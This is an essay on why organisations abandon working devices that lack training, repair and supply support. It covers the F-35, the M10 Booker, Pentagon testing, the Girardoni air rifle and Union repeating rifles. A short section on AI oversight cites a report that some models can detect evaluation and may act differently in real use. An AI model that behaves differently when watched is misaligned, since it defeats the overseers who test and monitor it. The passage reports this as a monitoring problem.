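# How organisations respond to technologies that need new training and maintenance infrastructure

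## What a support chain is and how its absence stops a working device

A new device needs people trained to use it, people who can repair it, and a steady flow of parts and supplies for as long as it stays in service. Armies, navies, companies and hospitals have at times rejected devices that worked as their makers promised, apparently for lack of the people, parts or routines to keep them running. The Girardoni air rifle, a repeating weapon that the Austrian army adopted around 1780 and had abandoned by 1815, may be an early example.

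A support chain is everything a device needs to keep working: trained users, repairers, spare parts, supplies, facilities and the routines that connect them. An office printer needs all of these on a small scale. Staff need to know how to clear a paper jam. Toner and paper run out, and a technician has to replace worn rollers. The printer needs a socket and a network connection, and someone has to reorder toner before the last cartridge is empty. If nobody does, the printer stops even though nothing in it has broken.

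### The parts and what they cost

The military calls this work sustainment, which means keeping equipment usable after delivery through maintenance, parts, supply and training. *Eight logistics elements*, a short guide to a scheme by Ben Blanchard, distinguishes between units that a workshop can repair and reuse, components that it can only replace, and consumables such as lubricants. The distinction matters because a repairable unit needs a workshop and transport there and back, while a lubricant needs only regular delivery. The guide also includes test equipment, storage and technical data. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their systems, includes "levels of repair" in its maintenance planning, meaning it decides which faults the crew fixes on the spot and which go to a depot.

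Operating and support costs make up about 70 percent of what a weapon system costs over its whole life, according to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. That includes crews' pay and fuel as well as maintenance, engineering support and upgrades. An older device would also have needed a crew and fuel, so the figure doesn't measure how much a new device adds to running costs.

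Buyers also forecast support costs badly. Of 36 systems that the Pentagon reviewed in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, 14 had costs at least 25 percent above the latest independent estimate or at least 50 percent above the original one. Some of that growth came from decisions to keep systems in service longer rather than from forecasting errors.

Routines are the easiest part of the chain to overlook because they are not physical objects. The US Army has a software update that should fix a well-known maintenance problem with a remotely operated weapons station, but GAO found that the Army had not finished rolling it out to its units. GAO estimated that completing the rollout would save more than $130 million over the programme's remaining life of roughly 30 years.

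Short arithmetic explains how a gap in the chain stops a sound device. The share of time for which a device is usable is

$$A = \frac{T_{\text{up}}}{T_{\text{up}} + T_{\text{down}}}$$

where $T_{\text{up}}$ is the average running time between failures and $T_{\text{down}}$ is the average time from a failure until the device runs again, including any wait for a part or a repairer. Take a machine that fails once in 100 hours and needs 10 hours of repair. With the part at hand, it is usable 91 percent of the time. If the part takes a further 190 hours to arrive, the same machine with the same failure rate is usable 33 percent of the time. A badly made machine that fails every 5 hours, with every spare on the shelf and the same 10-hour repair, also comes out at 33 percent. An officer who sees only a row of idle machines cannot tell bad supply from bad design.

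The F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive weapon system, shows what can happen when an organisation buys a device before putting enough support in place. *F-35 Sustainment* (GAO, 2026) reports that the share of time the aircraft could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, while the US fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800. These figures imply roughly 300 usable aircraft at the start and 350 at the end, though the estimate is loose because the rate leaves out aircraft that are away from their units. The F-35 programme office blamed early choices by the programme and the armed services, which put aircraft purchases ahead of depots and repair capacity and underestimated how many spares the fleet would need. The office now wants about $13.7 billion more than planned through fiscal year 2031, around half of it for spare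 parts and repair materials, and aims for a rate of 80 percent by 2030. However, Air Force officials attributed the 2025 fall partly to late software, which left new aircraft unfit for missions when they arrived.

### Refusal, withdrawal and confinement

Organisations often reject the device, the opposite of what the Pentagon did with the F-35. Rejection takes three forms: an organisation may refuse to buy the device, withdraw it after a trial or a period of service, or confine it to a small specialist unit, where a few trained people and one workshop can maintain every device.

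Refusal, withdrawal and confinement each leave different evidence. A refusal leaves letters and perhaps test results, but historians have to guess how the device would have held up with ordinary users. Withdrawal leaves repair logs and complaints. Confinement to specialist units comes closest to an experiment. If specialists keep a device working for years after ordinary units failed to, the device was probably sound and the ordinary units lacked support. The comparison is still imperfect, because specialist units also tend to get better recruits and narrower tasks.

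### Rival reasons for turning a device down

The four main alternatives to missing support as an explanation are price, defects that appear only in field use, a poor fit with doctrine or strategy, and a threat to somebody's status or career. Several can apply to the same case. The people involved also had motives for naming one reason and keeping quiet about another, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as evidence for each.

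If lack of support was the obstacle, people at the time should have written about unmet requests for spares, untrained crews or the likely cost of a workshop. Idle devices should have been waiting for parts or for people to repair them. The best evidence comes later, from whether the device recovers once somebody supplies the support. The F-35 will provide a test of this kind by 2030. If the rate climbs towards 80 percent once the depots and spares are in place, the programme office had the right diagnosis. If it stays near 44 percent, the design or the software is more to blame.

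A defect that appears only in the field causes frequent failures even where spares and trained repairers are available. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), rates systems separately for operational effectiveness and operational suitability. Effectiveness is roughly whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the system, and suitability is roughly whether troops can keep it running and use it safely. A device can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, the office found that a new airborne jammer performed as well as its predecessor on the test ranges, and in some cases better, but was "currently not suitable for supporting operational missions", mainly because of poor reliability. The M16 rifle is an older example. According to the watchdog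 group POGO, American troops received it without adequate testing and it failed in combat.

Defects and missing support are hard to tell apart because an unreliable device needs more support. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of Pentagon purchasing, notes that systems that miss their reliability targets need more maintenance and spare parts over their lives. A stock of spares that would have been ample at the promised failure rate runs out at the actual rate, so a shortage of spares does not rule out a design fault.

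If an organisation rejected a device because of its price, its budget papers should compare the device with a cheaper rival, and it should have changed its mind once the price fell. But most of the lifetime cost of a weapon comes after purchase, so an official who wrote that a device was too expensive may have been objecting to the cost of upkeep, and so to the support chain, rather than to the purchase price. Only a breakdown of the cost can show which the official meant.

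Doctrine is an armed force's settled idea of how it will fight. A device may work well and be easy to maintain but serve a doctrine that the force has dropped. It is a sign of this when the force gives up the task along with the device, or when another organisation with different plans adopts the device.

The M10 Booker, an armoured vehicle with a large gun that the US Army ordered for its infantry brigades, shows how hard the sorting can be even for a recent case. DOT&E's *M10 Booker* records that the Army completed live-fire tests in March 2025 and operational tests in April, then cancelled the programme in June. In its official announcement, *Army to cease procurement of M10 Booker Combat Vehicles* (2025), the U.S. Army cited "current world events" and its strategic objectives. A month earlier the Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, had given a blunter account, reported in The Washington Times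 (2025): "We got the Booker wrong." The Army had wanted a small, agile tank that it could airdrop into places closed to ordinary tanks, but the Booker weighed 42 tons, which was too heavy to airdrop. Just before field tests, officials had also discovered that most bridges at Fort Campbell in Kentucky would not bear its weight.

There are therefore three possible reasons for the cancellation: the Army's strategy changed, the vehicle was too heavy for its purpose, and the bridges at its base could not carry it. The bridges seem the weakest reason, since an army that badly wanted the vehicle could have strengthened them or based it elsewhere. It is harder to choose between strategy and weight, because the announcement is good evidence of what the Army was prepared to say in public but weaker evidence of why it cancelled the vehicle.

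Threats to status and careers are the hardest reason for resistance to prove, since few people admit in writing that they oppose a device because it threatens their position. The evidence has to be indirect, such as opponents clustering in the branch that stands to lose, technical objections that fail when checked, or resistance that ends when new people take over although the support chain has not improved. Career motives explain rather little if officers with nothing to lose raised the same objections, or if the device's own champions ended up complaining about spares.

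### Hindsight and test conditions

People remember rejections of technologies that later succeeded, such as Western Union turning down the telephone, and tend to forget rejections of devices that then vanished. If an army refuses 100 devices in a century and is right about 95 of them, writers will fill books with the five mistakes, and readers will conclude that armies habitually reject good ideas. Famous cases can show how a rejection came about, but not how often organisations get such decisions wrong.

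In many cases, the organisation refused an earlier version of the device than the one that succeeded. By the time the successful version arrived, its parts had become cheap and its users had grown up with similar machines. Whether a refusal was reasonable depends on what the organisation could have known about the version it refused and what the support would have cost at the time.

The claim that a device "worked" also deserves suspicion, since it often means only that the device worked under test conditions. The Pentagon separates developmental tests, done while engineers are still improving the design, from operational tests, in which typical military users and maintainers work with the system in realistic conditions. The National Research Council reports that half of the 52 major systems that the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) described to Congress between 2006 and 2011 missed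 their reliability thresholds, yet all 52 went on to full-rate production. Over the nine years before fiscal year 2025, DOT&E found 77 of 159 systems operationally suitable, so about half did not earn a clean rating. In fiscal year 2025 it found 3 of 13 suitable, though thirteen systems are too few to establish a decline. The other ten had problems with reliability, availability, safety and training, several of which a demonstration by the maker's own staff would tend to hide.

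Operational tests also have limits. In 2025, DOT&E judged the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations. Some of the others fell short because the system tested differed from the one that troops would receive. DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes now. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a GAO audit of the office's oversight list, which held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal year 2021 to 2024 and then shrank sharply within a year. The office's own count was 173 systems at the end of September 2025. Some programmes were removed for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But staff cuts left the remaining officers with more programmes each, often outside their field. GAO concluded that weapons had become more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it did not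 point to a confirmed case.

### What AI systems need after installation

Software also has a support chain, and the parts are less familiar when the software is artificial intelligence. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in a large body of example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It can lose accuracy even when its code stays the same. For example, a model that predicts which patients will fall seriously ill relies on patterns in the records of earlier patients. If the hospital changes its tests or starts treating a different population, those patterns fit less well. This loss of accuracy is called drift, and it follows from changes in the data or in the practice around the model after its developers built it. To catch drift, somebody has to keep comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and somebody then has to update the model and test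 it again.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction between steps. It might read a customer's complaint, look up the order and issue a refund. Agents are harder to test than rifles. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that an agent may produce different results when given exactly the same task twice, so one successful trial proves little. They also cite findings that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

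An AI system's oversight infrastructure is the people, tools, records and authority needed to check what the system does and to correct or stop it. Without authority, a clerk could spot a wrong refund but not block it. Supervisors also need enough time. One of the worries that Rao and colleagues collected is that human supervisors may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of the systems they watch.

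Their report sorts monitoring into six kinds. Organisations need to check whether the system still does its job, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has on people. The material came from 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants and papers described high costs, trouble hiring and training qualified staff, and suppliers who release new versions faster than customers can check them. Developers also often cannot see how customers use their models, and customers cannot see inside the models. This testimony is useful for learning which difficulties practitioners meet, but not for estimating how often monitoring fails.

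A navy can list the spares, tools and skills that a pump requires because engineers have maintained pumps for a long time. The support an AI system needs is less well understood. One workshop participant said of AI systems, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants also reported a lack of monitoring standards and vetted tools. An organisation that wants to support an AI system properly therefore has to work out part of the list for itself, usually while the system is already running.

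## The Girardoni air rifle in the Austrian army, 1780 to 1815

The Austrian army planned the support for its air rifle in detail, down to the number of gunsmiths per hundred weapons, but went to war with only part of that support in place. The rifle's inventor, Bartholomäus Girardoni (also spelt Girandoni), was a gunsmith from the Tyrolean Alps who worked in Vienna. He first tried to build a gunpowder repeating rifle. *Are you fluent in German* (Cramer, 2023) quotes a German arms journal as saying that the magazine exploded in 1780 and shattered his left arm. He continued his work with an iron hand and used compressed air instead of gunpowder.

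*Girandoni style air rifles and pistols* (Beeman, 1999) takes the rifle's service history from a 1964–65 study by Walter Hummelberger and Leo Scharer, and much of its account of the mechanism from Geoffrey Baker and Colin Currie, who drew surviving rifles part by part. Beeman, an American collector, founded an airgun company and owned one of the rifles, so he has some reason to think well of it, but he quotes its critics at length.

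### How the rifle fired without powder

The butt of the rifle was a hollow iron cone that held compressed air, and a soldier could unscrew it and fit a full one. Defense Media Network's *The Girandoni Air Rifle* gives the pressure as 800 pounds per square inch, about 54 times atmospheric pressure. Girardoni's workshop riveted the cone from iron sheet and sealed the seam with molten brazing metal. A valve faced with hard leather closed the front end, and the valve's spring was brass because moisture from the air would have rusted an iron one.

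A tube alongside the barrel held the lead balls, nominally 20, though it had room for 22. To load, the rifleman pointed the muzzle upwards and pushed a bar that slid crosswise through the breech. This brought a hollow in the bar level with the tube, and a ball rolled in. When he let go, a flat spring pushed the bar back, lining the ball up behind the barrel.

He then pulled back a hammer like a musket's, which turned an internal part, the tumbler, against a strong mainspring. When he pulled the trigger, the mainspring turned the tumbler back, and a wedge on the tumbler pushed a pin that opened the reservoir's valve. Air rushed out and drove the ball up the barrel. As the tumbler kept turning, the wedge slid out of its notch, and the valve's spring and the pressure behind it snapped the valve shut. The valve therefore opened for only a short, fixed part of the hammer's travel, which limited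 how much air each shot used. Simpler air guns lacked this safeguard. *Entdeckungen und Experimente zur Entwicklung der Windbüchsen* (Wolf, 2023) reproduces old instructions for hunting air guns, which warn that an owner who lowers the hammer slowly may hold the valve open until all the air has gone.

A rifleman could fire all 22 balls in less than a minute, according to Beeman. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, says a skilled and lucky soldier could fire a musket at most three times a minute. The air rifle was about seven times as fast over the first minute, and the rifleman carried four tin tubes, each holding 20 more balls, to refill the magazine. Baker and Currie found no military shoulder weapon with comparable firepower before the American Spencer rifle of 1860. The air rifle also made no smoke and left no powder residue in the barrel. Beeman fired a replica and found it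 fairly loud, though quieter than a firearm of equal power, which contradicts the legend that the rifle was silent.

Its power is harder to establish. Forgotten Weapons, a website on historical firearms, gives the ball's speed as 400 to 450 feet per second, but its *1789 Girardoni Air Rifle* gives about 1,000. Baker and Currie say only "at least 500". A ball's energy rises with the square of its speed, so the highest figure implies five or six times the energy of the lowest. Most accounts put the useful range at roughly 125 to 150 yards with a full reservoir, which was ample for the fighting of the time.

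### The work of filling a reservoir

Defense Media Network reports that a full reservoir could fire up to 80 shots. August Haller, an Austrian military writer, gave a lower figure of 30 in 1891. He wrote that the first ten shots were effective to about 150 paces, the next ten to about 120 and the last ten to 100, after which the pressure was too low. The equipment the army issued fits Haller's figure better, since each man received about 100 balls and three reservoirs (one on the rifle and two spare), or about 33 balls per reservoir.

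To refill a reservoir by hand, the soldier screwed it onto a long thin pump, stood on the pump's foot pedal and moved the reservoir up and down. The usual figure of 1,500 strokes for a refill appears to come from a modern test of a different weapon, a Viennese air rifle made by Heiberger in about 1750 and later converted to Girardoni's repeating system. Currie told Beeman that this rifle needed 1,500 strokes to return to working pressure after 20 shots. The army's rifle may have needed somewhat more or fewer.

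The order of magnitude is believable all the same. If no air leaks, the number of strokes is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{P}{P_0} \cdot \frac{V_r}{V_p}$$

where $P/P_0$ is the pressure in the reservoir as a multiple of atmospheric pressure, $V_r$ is the volume of the reservoir and $V_p$ is the volume of ordinary air that one stroke takes in. With a pressure of 54 atmospheres, 1,500 strokes means that each stroke supplied about a twenty-eighth of the reservoir's volume. A fatter pump would have needed fewer strokes, but no soldier could have worked it. At 800 pounds per square inch, a piston one centimetre across pushes back with a force of about 44 kilograms. A piston two centimetres across pushes back with about 177 kilograms, more than the weight of two men.

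Hunting air guns were easier to fill. The instructions in Wolf's article give 200 to 400 strokes for a full reservoir, presumably at lower pressure, with a stop every 50 or 60 strokes to let the pump cool. According to another text, a second man may have to help after the first hundred.

Beeman estimates that filling one of Girardoni's reservoirs took half an hour of hard pumping, which works out at 50 strokes a minute without a rest. Filling all three would take 4,500 strokes and an hour and a half. At Haller's figure of 30 useful shots per reservoir, a man who had to refill his own could average one shot a minute at most. Even at Defense Media Network's figure of 80, he would only have matched a fast musketeer. The rifle's great advantage in rate of fire lasted for about 100 shots, and after that it depended on somebody else filling the reservoirs.

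### A support plan for 1,000 rifles

Girardoni and the army knew this from the start. He designed a wheeled pump to fill large numbers of reservoirs behind the lines, and a two-axle wagon to carry up to 1,000 charged ones. Runners were to take full reservoirs forward to the riflemen and bring the empty ones back. Beeman thinks the men at the central pumps kept the reservoirs mostly under water while filling them, which would have carried off the heat. The soldier's own long pump was mainly for topping up.

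Emperor Joseph II, the rifle's chief supporter, took an interest in the smallest details, including the training. He had a low opinion of the ordinary soldier's intelligence and wanted each man trained as soon as he got the rifle, "in individual parts and not too much at once". The army settled on two corporals and one officer, all specially trained, for every 20 riflemen. A trained journeyman gunsmith was to look after each 100 rifles, with a stock of seals, mainsprings and replacement reservoirs.

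These ratios give the following totals for 1,000 rifles.

| Part of the support chain | Planned ratio | Total for 1,000 rifles |
|---|---|---|
| Air reservoirs | 3 per rifle | 3,000 |
| Loading tubes | 4 per rifle | 4,000 |
| Hand pumps | 1 for every second soldier | 500 |
| Wheeled pumps | 1 per 5 rifles | 200 |
| Wagons | 1 per 1,000 charged reservoirs | 2, if they held the spare reservoirs |
| Trained corporals | 2 per 20 riflemen | 100 |
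| Trained officers | 1 per 20 riflemen | 50 |
| Gunsmiths | 1 per 100 rifles | 10 |

The plan needed 160 specially trained people for 1,000 riflemen, about one for every six, not counting the runners, the wagon drivers and the men turning the pumps. Some of the corporals and officers would have served with the riflemen anyway, so part of the extra work was training them. No musket regiment needed the gunsmiths or the 200 wheeled pumps.

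Girardoni's workshop built two wheeled pumps. If we assume that each could fill a reservoir in five minutes, the two would have needed 125 hours of continuous pumping to fill all 3,000 reservoirs, while 200 such pumps would have needed an hour and a quarter. With only two, the work would have fallen on the 500 hand pumps, each of which had to fill six reservoirs. At half an hour per reservoir, this would have taken three hours of continuous pumping every time the force used up its air.

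The rifles were late as well. The workshop had finished only 274 of them by 1784, partly because it was also making flintlock repeaters. Beeman writes that when the Ottoman Empire declared war on Russia, Austria's ally, in August 1787, only some rifles and pumps were ready for war. When Austria entered the war in early 1788, the workshop had made about 1,000 rifles, but the depot at Petrovaradin, a fortress on the Danube, held only 200 complete sets. In April it held 500. The remaining rifles presumably lacked reservoirs, pumps or other equipment.

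### The Turkish war

Joseph soon wrote that the army had "a miserable bunch of riflemen", none of them fit to serve with the air rifle. By the end of November 1788, less than a year into the war, he seems to have ordered the army to take the rifles away from the troops. Beeman is cautious about this order, but Forgotten Weapons, which recommends his article, states it as fact.

The best evidence of what went wrong is a report written on 21 July 1789 by the Duke of Colloredo, the general in charge of the artillery. He wrote that the rifle's construction made it harder to use than an ordinary gun and that soldiers had to handle it with great care. The men were unsure how it worked and needed close supervision. The rifles broke down after a very short time, until "no more than one third of them" remained usable. He added that repairing and replacing them had taken the whole winter.

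The plan called for one gunsmith per 100 rifles. If two thirds of the rifles failed, each gunsmith had about 67 to repair, assuming the army had found and trained all the gunsmiths it wanted. With that load, a winter of repairs is about what one would expect. But either a fragile weapon or a slow workshop could have left only one third of the rifles usable, and Colloredo's report does not give the number of breakdowns separately from the time each repair took.

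In the passage that Beeman translates, Colloredo did not mention empty reservoirs or missing pumps. This is a little surprising, since few of the wheeled pumps existed. Perhaps the rifles broke before the air supply became the main difficulty, or perhaps Colloredo had no reason to mention it because he was explaining the winter's repairs.

### Tyrolean sharpshooters and the store at Olmütz

The army then decided to issue the rifle only to selected Tyrolean sharpshooters with special training. According to Beeman, Joseph's last order before he died in February 1790 was to pick the most promising and skilful soldiers for it. But the reissue took years. Forgotten Weapons dates it to 1792, while Beeman says the rifles were still in store on 16 December of that year, partly because they needed so much repair but mainly because the emperor was no longer there to press for their reissue.

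The Tyrolean corps called the rifles "really accurate and effective" in the Turkish war and in 1790 against Prussia. The Turkish war ended in 1791, before the reissue, so this praise must refer to rifles that the corps already had. Austria and Prussia did not fight in 1790 either, but mobilised against each other and then settled at Reichenbach. The corps may have given an honest opinion of the rifle's accuracy, which nobody disputes, but its praise is poor evidence that the rifles lasted any better in specialists' hands. A count of usable rifles after a season with the Tyroleans, to compare with Colloredo's one third, would be far more useful.

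When the army later issued the rifles, it kept the wheeled pumps and a shorter type of hand pump behind the lines. An enemy who captured a rifle would soon run out of compressed air, as would an Austrian rifleman who was cut off from the pumps.

Accounts of when the rifle's service ended differ by more than a decade. Hummelberger and Scharer say the army retired the rifles to Olmütz, a fortress town in Moravia, in 1815. Beeman reports this, but elsewhere in the same article gives "about 1810". Lot-Art's *An Austrian M 1779 repeating airgun, Girardoni system*, an auction entry that cites the arms historian Erich Gabriel, gives only 21 years of service, while the journal that Cramer quotes gives more than 35. The longer figure fits a count from 1780 to 1815. Beeman dates the first deliveries to between 1787 and 1791, and 21 years from then would end between 1808 and 1812. The writers may therefore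 disagree less about what happened than about when service began and whether a stored rifle counts as in service.

The number of rifles built is also uncertain. Hummelberger and Scharer give about 1,500, and Gabriel gives 1,300 as the number available during the war in 1788 and 1789. Both figures can be right if the workshop kept producing rifles afterwards. Two surviving rifles have the serial numbers 1471 and 1493, which supports a total near 1,500 if Girardoni numbered them from one and left no large gaps. Gabriel's figure is hard to reconcile with the 500 complete sets of April 1788, unless "available" includes rifles without their equipment.

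A popular story has Napoleon ordering the execution of any Austrian caught with an air rifle. Beeman, following the arms historian Fred Baer, rejects it and states that the rifles were never used against Napoleon's troops. Defense Media Network is slightly less certain, saying they "apparently never" were. In a comment below its article, a reader passes on an Austrian military attaché's recollection that a light infantry unit used some of them against the French in Italy. This is second-hand hearsay from nearly two centuries after the events, though it is realistic in saying that only a third of the unit carried air rifles and the rest had ordinary ones. If Beeman is right, Austria had several hundred repeating rifles while it fought France for much of the period from 1792 to 1815, but did not use them in that fighting.

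### Why the army gave it up

The evidence is strongest for upkeep and training, because Colloredo named both at the time and had no obvious reason to invent them. The old instructions in Wolf's article show how unfamiliar the upkeep was. The valve leather must never dry out, so the owner puts a few drops of oil beaten with water on it at every filling. If the pin that opens the valve wears down, the shots are weak even with a full reservoir. If the pin is too long, the first shots are strong but the power drops after three or four. The remedy is to lengthen or shorten the pin slightly, which an armourer who had worked only on flintlocks had no reason to know. According to the same text, not every gunsmith can build a good air gun. One owner had two burst, one of them at the thirty-seventh stroke of the pump, although it normally took 200 or more. He blamed fumes from the oil and beer inside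 it.

These texts are about hunting guns, but Girardoni's rifle was more complicated than most of them. Beeman also points to a weakness specific to its receiver, the central part that joins barrel, lock and reservoir. Only the upper half was solid metal, and the lower half was formed by stock wood and the trigger guard. So the design was fragile, and the army knew it, or it would not have planned for so many trained supervisors. It is probably wrong to try to separate the rifle's defects from gaps in its support here. Colloredo's men repaired or replaced the broken rifles over a winter, which is evidence against a flaw beyond repair but does not show that the rifles would have survived the next campaign.

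Slow production made it harder to equip and train the troops. The same small workshop had to supply the rifles, reservoirs, pumps and valves, so an order for more rifles delayed the equipment needed to use them. Many of the sets arrived after the war had begun, which left less time for training, and the careful course of lessons that Joseph wanted is unlikely to have taken place at the front. Gabriel writes in the auction entry that the rifles were extremely expensive to make and that their number fell sharply in the years after the Turkish war. Girardoni died in 1799. Defense Media Network writes that some of the materials and methods were trade secrets that died with the craftsmen. If so, a rifle that broke beyond repair after 1799 was hard to replace at any price.

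The missing wheeled pumps are a similar case. Every calculation suggests that a large force could not have kept firing without them, but the documents Beeman quotes describe breakdowns and clumsy soldiers as the problem. The lack of pumps would have become decisive if the rifles had lasted long enough in battle to need them.

Emperor Joseph ordered the withdrawal himself while he was still keen on the weapon, so the loss of his patronage cannot explain it. That loss does help to explain why the Tyroleans waited so long. Joseph was the rifle's most powerful supporter, and his eventual agreement that the troops could not manage it also counts against jealousy or fear for careers as the reason for the withdrawal.

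Defense Media Network mainly blames doctrine. Armies of the period fought in lines that exchanged volleys at close range, many officers thought it dishonourable to pick off individual opponents, and Napoleon disbanded his rifle units in 1807 because rifles were expensive and slow to load. This explains why no general asked for tens of thousands of air rifles. It explains less about the Austrian army, which had sharpshooters and wanted to give them this weapon. Girardoni had also solved the problem of slow loading, and Colloredo did not object to the rifle on the grounds that it had no place in battle.

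### Whether the rifle worked

The rifle's mechanism plainly worked. Beeman and others have fired exact replicas, and gunmakers in Vienna and London kept building rifles and shotguns on the same system for wealthy hunters long after the army had lost interest. A hunter fired a few shots in a day, could have a servant pump the gun and took it back to its maker when it leaked. Meriwether Lewis carried an air rifle across North America between 1803 and 1806, and Beeman argues that a Girardoni he later owned was that rifle. Lewis used it mostly to impress the peoples he met, so he could pump it up in private beforehand, and his party managed to repair its mainspring on the way.

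Soldiers needed the rifle to fire on whatever day the enemy chose, after weeks in a wet camp and with one gunsmith looking after 100 rifles. It failed to do so in 1788, and the army's decision to withdraw it looks sensible. A soldier whose rifle broke had no musket to fall back on, and neither Joseph nor Colloredo could know in advance which rifles would still work. These problems are missing from the comparison on paper, where a rifle that fires seven times as fast as a musket is worth more even if only a third of the stock is usable. Joseph and Colloredo could have trained the corporals and gunsmiths first, issued 200 complete sets to the Tyroleans alone, and waited to see how many survived a campaign, but the war came before the workshop had supplied enough equipment to try this.

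## Repeating rifles in the Union Army, 1861 to 1865

The next military rifle with firepower comparable to Girardoni's was the American Spencer, which the Connecticut inventor Christopher Spencer patented in March 1860. In December 1861, Brigadier General James Ripley, the Chief of Ordnance responsible for the Union Army's weapons and ammunition, advised the government not to buy it. Several of his reasons concerned ammunition supply and upkeep. The Secretary of War had 10,000 Spencers ordered before the end of the month. By 1864 the army was buying every one the factory could make, but after the Civil War it went back to single-shot rifles and kept them until the 1890s.

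### How the repeaters worked and what they fired

The standard infantry weapon was the Springfield, a rifle loaded from the muzzle. The soldier tore open a paper cartridge with his teeth, poured the powder down the barrel, pushed the bullet after it with a ramrod and put a percussion cap, which held a little explosive, on a nipple at the rear. Essential Civil War Curriculum, an online reference work, says he could fire about three shots a minute at best, and one or two in combat. He usually stood to load, which made him easier to hit.

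A breech-loader opens at the rear of the barrel, so a soldier can load it lying down. He could fire the Sharps, a single-shot breech-loader, eight to ten times a minute. The Spencer, a repeater, held seven cartridges in a tube in its butt, and a lever ejected the empty case and loaded the next round. A soldier could fire all seven in ten seconds, but this overheated the barrel, and 14 shots a minute was a more comfortable rate. The Henry, a rival repeater from Oliver Winchester's company, held 16 cartridges in a tube under the barrel.

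Both repeaters depended on a new kind of cartridge. A copper case held the bullet, the powder and, inside a hollow rim at its base, the explosive that ignited the powder when the hammer struck. The case kept out water and stopped gas from escaping at the breech. The cartridge was hard to make, and Thomas, in *Federal Ammunition for Civil War Breechloading Carbines and Rifles*, lists 16 steps. Workers punched discs from sheet copper, pressed them into cups, softened them with heat, drew them out twice into tubes, trimmed them and formed the rim. They then forced the explosive into the rim and added the powder and bullet, taking care not to set off the batch. Five private firms made most of these cartridges during the war. A Spencer could not fire without them, just as a Girardoni could not fire without compressed air, and a soldier who ran out could not use paper cartridges borrowed from the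 man beside him.

### Ripley's letter of 9 December 1861

The Spencer had done well in tests before Ripley gave his opinion. The Navy's John Dahlgren fired 500 rounds with one misfire and ordered 700 rifles in June 1861. Alexander Dyer, an army ordnance officer, fired one 80 times and also tried it after burying it in sand and soaking it in salt water. Secretary of War Simon Cameron then had Ripley examine the reports on the Spencer and the Henry and the makers' offers. Ripley's reply is in the official records of the war, in *Series III Volume I- Serial 122*.

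He objected that both rifles needed special ammunition and could not fire ordinary cartridges or loose powder and ball. This was true, and later experience with another weapon showed how much it could matter. In April 1864 the Ordnance Department tried to have a federal arsenal make cartridges for the Burnside carbine, a short cavalry rifle. According to Thomas, it found that a single Connecticut firm made all the brass cases in the country and was already at full capacity. Factories could also burn down, as the Gibbs carbine factory did during the New York draft riots of 1863.

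Ripley thought the rifles were too heavy with a full magazine. A full magazine added little weight to the Spencer. Its seven rounds would weigh a little over half a pound if each weighed about as much as a musket's bullet and powder, and the soldier would otherwise have carried them in his pouch.

Ripley also wanted to know whether cartridges in the magazine would get crushed on horseback, whether they were safe to transport and whether the magazine spring would survive long use. These worries were sensible: in September 1862 a lieutenant near Sharpsburg, Maryland, reported that the Smith carbine's rubber cartridges leaked powder through a hole in the base as the men rode. The Spencer's copper cartridge had no hole, but Ripley could not have known from a few test firings how well it would hold up on campaign.

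He wrote that only field trials could settle a rifle's value, and the favourable reports had recommended buying enough rifles for such a trial. Yet he advised against accepting either offer and did not propose a smaller purchase, which is the weakest part of the letter. In May 1862 a government commission on arms contracts, under Joseph Holt, proposed the obvious middle course of ordering 1,000 of a promising weapon, giving them to troops, and having company captains report every quarter how many needed repair.

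Ripley saw no important advantage in repeating rifles over other breech-loaders, which he thought fired fast enough. He called the multiplication of weapons and ammunition "decidedly objectionable" and wanted to adopt new types only on full evidence that they were greatly superior. His objection was fair, since by the end of the war the army had more than twenty brands of breech-loader, nearly all with their own cartridges. But he also added to the variety by importing hundreds of thousands of European muskets.

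His objection to the "very high prices" is easier to check. Official totals in *chapter 13 dreaded horizontal shot tower* (2017), a blog post on Civil War guns, average about $37 for each Spencer rifle and $25 for each carbine. *U.S. Army Rifle and Carbine Adoption Between 1865 and 1900* (Davis, 2007) gives the cost of a Springfield as about $12 from the government's armoury and $19 from contractors. An 1862 commission, in a passage in *The War of the Rebellion*, thought $16 would give a contractor a fair profit on a large order. Bunk, an American history website, puts the repeaters at more than three times the price of a musket, which is true of the Spencer rifle compared with the armoury's Springfields. But the armoury could not make enough of those, so the practical alternative was a contractor's musket at about half the Spencer's price.

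The government had already ordered nearly 73,000 breech-loading rifles and carbines for $2.25 million, according to the end of the letter in *Series III Volume I- Serial 122*. That is about $31 each, more than it later paid on average for a Spencer carbine. Price was therefore a reasonable objection to giving Spencers to the infantry, but not to the cavalry, who were getting expensive weapons anyway. The existing orders were a better argument for waiting, because manufacturers had delivered only about 19,000 of the 73,000 by the end of 1861.

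### An army short of every kind of rifle

Ripley had to arm a force that was growing from 16,000 men to over a million. The country entered the war with two major government armouries, and Union troops burned and abandoned the one at Harpers Ferry soon after the fighting began. Until the autumn of 1862, imports made up more than half of the weapons the army issued. Nobody knew how long the war would last, and converting the remaining armoury at Springfield to breech-loaders would have interrupted the supply of muskets. It was also hard to pick the right design. *Civil War Shoulder Arms (B)*, a Harvard teaching case (Williams, 1987), describes good inventions as scattered among many impractical ones.

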